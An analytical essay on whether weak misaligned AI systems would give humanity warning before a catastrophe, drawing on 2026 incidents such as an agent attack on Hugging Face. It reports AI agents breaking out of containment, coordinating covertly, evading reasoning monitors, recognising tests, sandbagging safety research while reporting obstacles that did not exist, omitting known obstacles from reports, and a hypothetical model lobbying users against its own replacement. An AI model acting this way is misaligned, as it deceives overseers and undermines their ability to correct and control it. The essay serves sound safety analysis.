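titotal thinks there will be many systems, partly because each version of a model counts separately. But only a few companies train the leading models, and a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the estimates comes from errors that every system shares. Then 1,000 systems have about a 14% chance of all waiting long enough, which is close to the figure for three independent ones. The shared error could also make them all attack far too soon, so a warning would remain likely but would no longer be nearly certain.

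Hostile systems might also agree to wait, but titotal expects differently trained systems to distrust one another and thinks an agreement could expose their plan. The attack on Hugging Face supports both possibilities, because agents with separate tasks organised themselves but also interfered with one another and left behind tens of thousands of messages.

The argument could also fail if progress were so fast that a system went from harmless to unstoppable before any weaker one attacked. titotal considers such a fast jump extremely unlikely, and ran further simulations with slower progress. In one, companies release systems over five years, during which the preparation time a new system needs falls from ten years to one. An overconfident early system still attacks first, typically after 1.7 years and more than seven years before it is ready.

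In another version, the releases are spread over 50 years and the time needed falls from 100 years to one. The warning disappears because early systems need many decades, and later ones overtake them while they wait. When titotal cut the initial figure from 100 years to 70, the premature attack came back. The result therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with how long weak systems expect to wait, and nobody knows either figure.

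The 2026 incidents don't directly test the simulation, because the agents were trying to complete tasks, not take power. They better fit titotal's broader claim that a well-meaning but incompetent system can also provide a warning, since the public is unlikely to care whether a machine that killed people was malicious or faulty.

### Would people understand the warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that people would learn much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could trace it because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded.

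Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Their example is flattery, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after several high-profile cases of harm to users.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect warnings to be ambiguous. The damage an AI does would not grow in proportion to its progress towards superintelligence, and an escape attempt only slightly better than the last would attract little attention. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they had to hurry to build better defences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that research to make viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted after the COVID pandemic, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory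 leak as its cause. They conclude that a warning helps only people who have already prepared a response.

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack went further than Yudkowsky and Soares would lead us to expect. It linked the agents' behaviour to training in teamwork and to particular training tasks that had rewarded cheating. This resembles an accident investigation, but it relied on records of behaviour, and nobody has identified what inside the model made it carry on in the way that NASA's engineers were able to identify the wiring.

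Developers may not always need that level of understanding. Doctors used many effective drugs before anyone knew how they worked, because trials had shown that patients got better. But a trial is good evidence only for patients like those who took part, and future AI systems may differ from today's in ways that matter.

titotal has a reply about ambiguity. One weak attack might lull people into a false sense of security, but a series of increasingly strong ones would be hard to ignore. Scott Alexander takes a similar view in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, published in July 2026. He thinks most people won't accept that a predictable problem is coming until it arrives, but that they do then start paying attention, which gives humanity "a few extra chances along the way". He doesn't expect this to work with a superintelligence, which would know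 better than to provide a warning.

### Fixes that no dangerous system has tested

Developers can safely test a fix only on systems that cannot do great harm. Eventually a system will be capable of great harm, and the fix will then have to work in conditions that no test has reproduced.

*Weak AGIs Kill Us First*, a forum essay by yrimon, explains one way this could go wrong. Suppose the company retrains its storage agent to stop deleting live databases. The agent may have learned never to delete them, or it may have learned to avoid deleting them only where somebody checks. Either way, it will pass every test it recognises as a check. The difference appears only when it finds a server it thinks nobody is watching, and a more capable agent will find more of those.

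yrimon proposes an experiment with a game. An agent loses points for forbidden actions, but only within sight of a watchtower. The researchers then place treasure out of sight, where the agent has to do something forbidden to reach it. The challenge is to train the agent to leave the treasure alone using only data from the watched areas. A method that succeeded would give developers some reason to think that good behaviour carries over to places they can't see.

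One reply is that capability usually grows in steps, so we can test each fix on a slightly more dangerous system. That helps if behaviour also changes gradually, but a system that held back until it could succeed would behave well at every step before the last. But titotal would answer that some systems will misjudge when they can succeed and reveal themselves by acting too early. How likely that is depends on how many independent attackers there are.

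We have a little evidence about how models behave outside tests. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that models that reasoned more about how they would be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. This is the opposite of what yrimon fears. But Anthropic had found that Mythos 5's answers about possible harm depended on whether it expected an outside observer to see them. Neither company was studying a system that could have seized power, so this evidence has the same limitation as the fixes.

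### When the warning is itself a catastrophe

yrimon's main argument is that we may not survive the weaker systems. Yudkowsky has defined a "powerful" AI as one that could invent and deploy biotechnology at least ten years ahead of the human state of the art. yrimon thinks a much weaker system could be just as deadly, for example by bribing people into starting a nuclear war, and therefore wants stricter safety standards for less capable systems.

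A weak system that can't make sure its successor will share its goals may also take a desperate gamble before it is replaced. In yrimon's example, a model urges all its users to lobby politicians against the next version. yrimon calls this a "fire alarm", because the current AI would be afraid of the future one.

A commenter doubted that an AI assistant would resist further development just because it was unsure it would keep its goals. An assistant trained to complete individual tasks might help improve itself without solving that problem. It wouldn't be gambling, but it wouldn't warn anyone either. Other commenters agreed that a catastrophe would not require superintelligence.

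titotal also accepts that weak systems can be dangerous, and notes that even a programmable calculator could kill billions if somebody connected it to nuclear launch systems. The example suggests a partial remedy. A weak system can do little without access, so strict permissions and physical barriers should work better against it than against a superintelligence. They work less well if the system can persuade people to act for it.

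The danger of weaker systems changes how reassuring titotal's early attacks are. Suppose that each one has a chance q of causing a catastrophe, and that people take effective action only after k of them. If the attacks are independent, then:

chance of getting through all k attacks = (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 5%, a society that acts after one attack has a 95% chance of reaching that point. One that needs ten attacks before it acts has a 60% chance, and one that needs twenty has 36%. A large number of warnings therefore helps only if people respond to the first few.

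### Did the fixes carry over in 2026?

OpenAI's first repair failed within three days. After agents had overloaded an internal service, its security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed one known weakness, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and started another board. The leaders of the response had not known about the first board, so they had repaired the service without addressing the agents' behaviour.

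Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks that learning from failures can work if developers find the underlying problem, but that a developer who patches each symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". He wrote this in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, published the day OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he argued that better safeguards would not be enough without changes to training, and that nobody knew what those changes should be.

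OpenAI then changed its training to make more use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting that a task is broken or stopping safely. It also began building exercises to teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Newer models at both OpenAI and Anthropic have done better on tests based on the summer's failures. These models differ from earlier ones in many other ways, though, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the fixes.

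Later models are less encouraging. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its scope. In November 2026 the company published safety results for the next version, which Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both 6.2 models scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often left known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

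Mowshowitz takes similar scores as a sign that safety is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. A more favourable reading is that the fixes kept up with a more capable model. The scores fit both readings, but the evasion results are a reason to trust the scores less.

A new fault is harder to reconcile with the favourable reading. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, also by Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra dropping working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading criteria for the safety tasks and 16% for the capabilities tasks. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed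 the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not show this fault. Soares said this kind of surprise means developers don't know what is going on inside their models. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy, and that Astra may simply be treating the tasks as suspicious but avoiding an open refusal. If he is right, training for caution could have contributed to the fault, though nobody has established this.

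The attack is weak evidence that alignment training fails. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, suspected in July that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved. He wasn't sure the training would have prevented the attack, but he warned people worried about AI against claiming too much.

So far, developers have been better at reducing known faults than at preventing new ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the fixed set of tests it uses to check whether repairs last covers only known problems, and it now also uses AI agents to search for others. A fair trial of the two views would have outsiders design new tests after the developer had finished training. The optimists would gain support if several generations of models did better on such tests, including realistic ones that the models did not recognise as tests. Yudkowsky and Soares would gain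 support if scores improved only on the old tests while each generation brought a new serious fault.

### More failures, or more reports?

Many of the failures disclosed after July had happened before it. OpenAI's agents opened the Medicare files and spent a stranger's tokens in June, and Anthropic's earliest known break-in was in January. The companies found these cases because they had started looking, and they also published more. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports that OpenAI released the six incidents in September as the first under a new disclosure framework. Neither the earlier failures nor the increase in disclosures is evidence that the July measures failed.

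Better searching can't explain failures that happened later. A model in training reached the internet on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened isolation, and on 17 October another prepared scripts for secretly copying email. Neither did anything like the damage done in July. The cases suggest that containment improved more than the models' behaviour did.

Detection may have improved too. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies locked their systems down quickly while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind the models' capabilities. The monitors failed to flag Astra's poor safety work, which supports her argument.

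Reports from ordinary users also increased. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects public posts on X in which people describe AI agents ignoring instructions, deceiving users or evading restrictions. It recorded more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Hindustan Times reports an average of 11.3 cases a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March.

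These figures depend on how many people use agents and how willing they are to post about failures. If use had grown by 30% and users had become 54% more likely to report a failure, the count would have doubled even if the agents had not changed. News of the Hugging Face attack could easily have encouraged people to post. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of this year's cases came from software developers, and that the centre thinks its total of more than 1,600 is probably too low.

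The centre also found that a larger share of cases had serious consequences. If publicity had only led people to post trivial complaints, that share should have fallen. The increase is some evidence of a real deterioration, though publicity may also have led people to post serious cases they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

The break-ins at several companies might have another common cause. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) asks whether the leading developers had all crossed the same capability threshold. OpenAI's review of its logs back to November 2025 could help answer this. If older models turn out to have often broken into outside systems, people had been missing the problem. If such cases begin only with the models of 2026, a threshold is more likely.

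### Did companies and governments act?

Earlier warnings had little effect. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several from the nine months before the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. An attacker then used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The theft received little coverage. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to.

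Digital Spirits suggests that the Hugging Face attack got more attention partly because it made a good story and the companies stressed its importance. If so, an equally severe failure could go unnoticed when a developer has less reason to publicise it.

The response in July and August was much stronger. OpenAI paused some of its training and moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. Employees had warned the company about weak internal security for years. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

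After the attack, leaders of a congressional subcommittee called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers to report critical incidents and submit to audits, and another that would require them to be able to shut their systems down quickly. Alexander cautioned that it was too soon to credit the attack for this activity.

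Some of the reaction fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that people would use a warning to promote what they already wanted. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington the following week to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Hugging Face, which benefits when developers share their models openly, emphasised that an open Chinese model had helped it investigate. Alexander points out that this model only analysed the attack afterwards and did not identify the culprit. He also criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort in the limited damage, arguing that a mild first symptom doesn't mean a disease is harmless.

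Altman's position had changed by August, when Mowshowitz quotes him as saying "it is a good time to slow down". But one company changing its mind may not achieve much. Alexander estimates that removing any single developer would slow AI progress by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would go elsewhere. He therefore favours a coordinated slowdown, preferably led by governments.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has meanwhile given four independent evaluators access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.

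Companies and governments did more after July than after the earlier warnings, but much of what they did is voluntary or unfinished. A company holding back a model while a competitor released one would be good evidence of lasting change, as would a published finding from the evaluators that led to an expensive delay. Binding rules that cover failures that cause no serious injury would be even better evidence. The pessimists' case would be stronger if another attack of the same size drew less attention than the first, or if companies used it as a reason to build more capable systems sooner.
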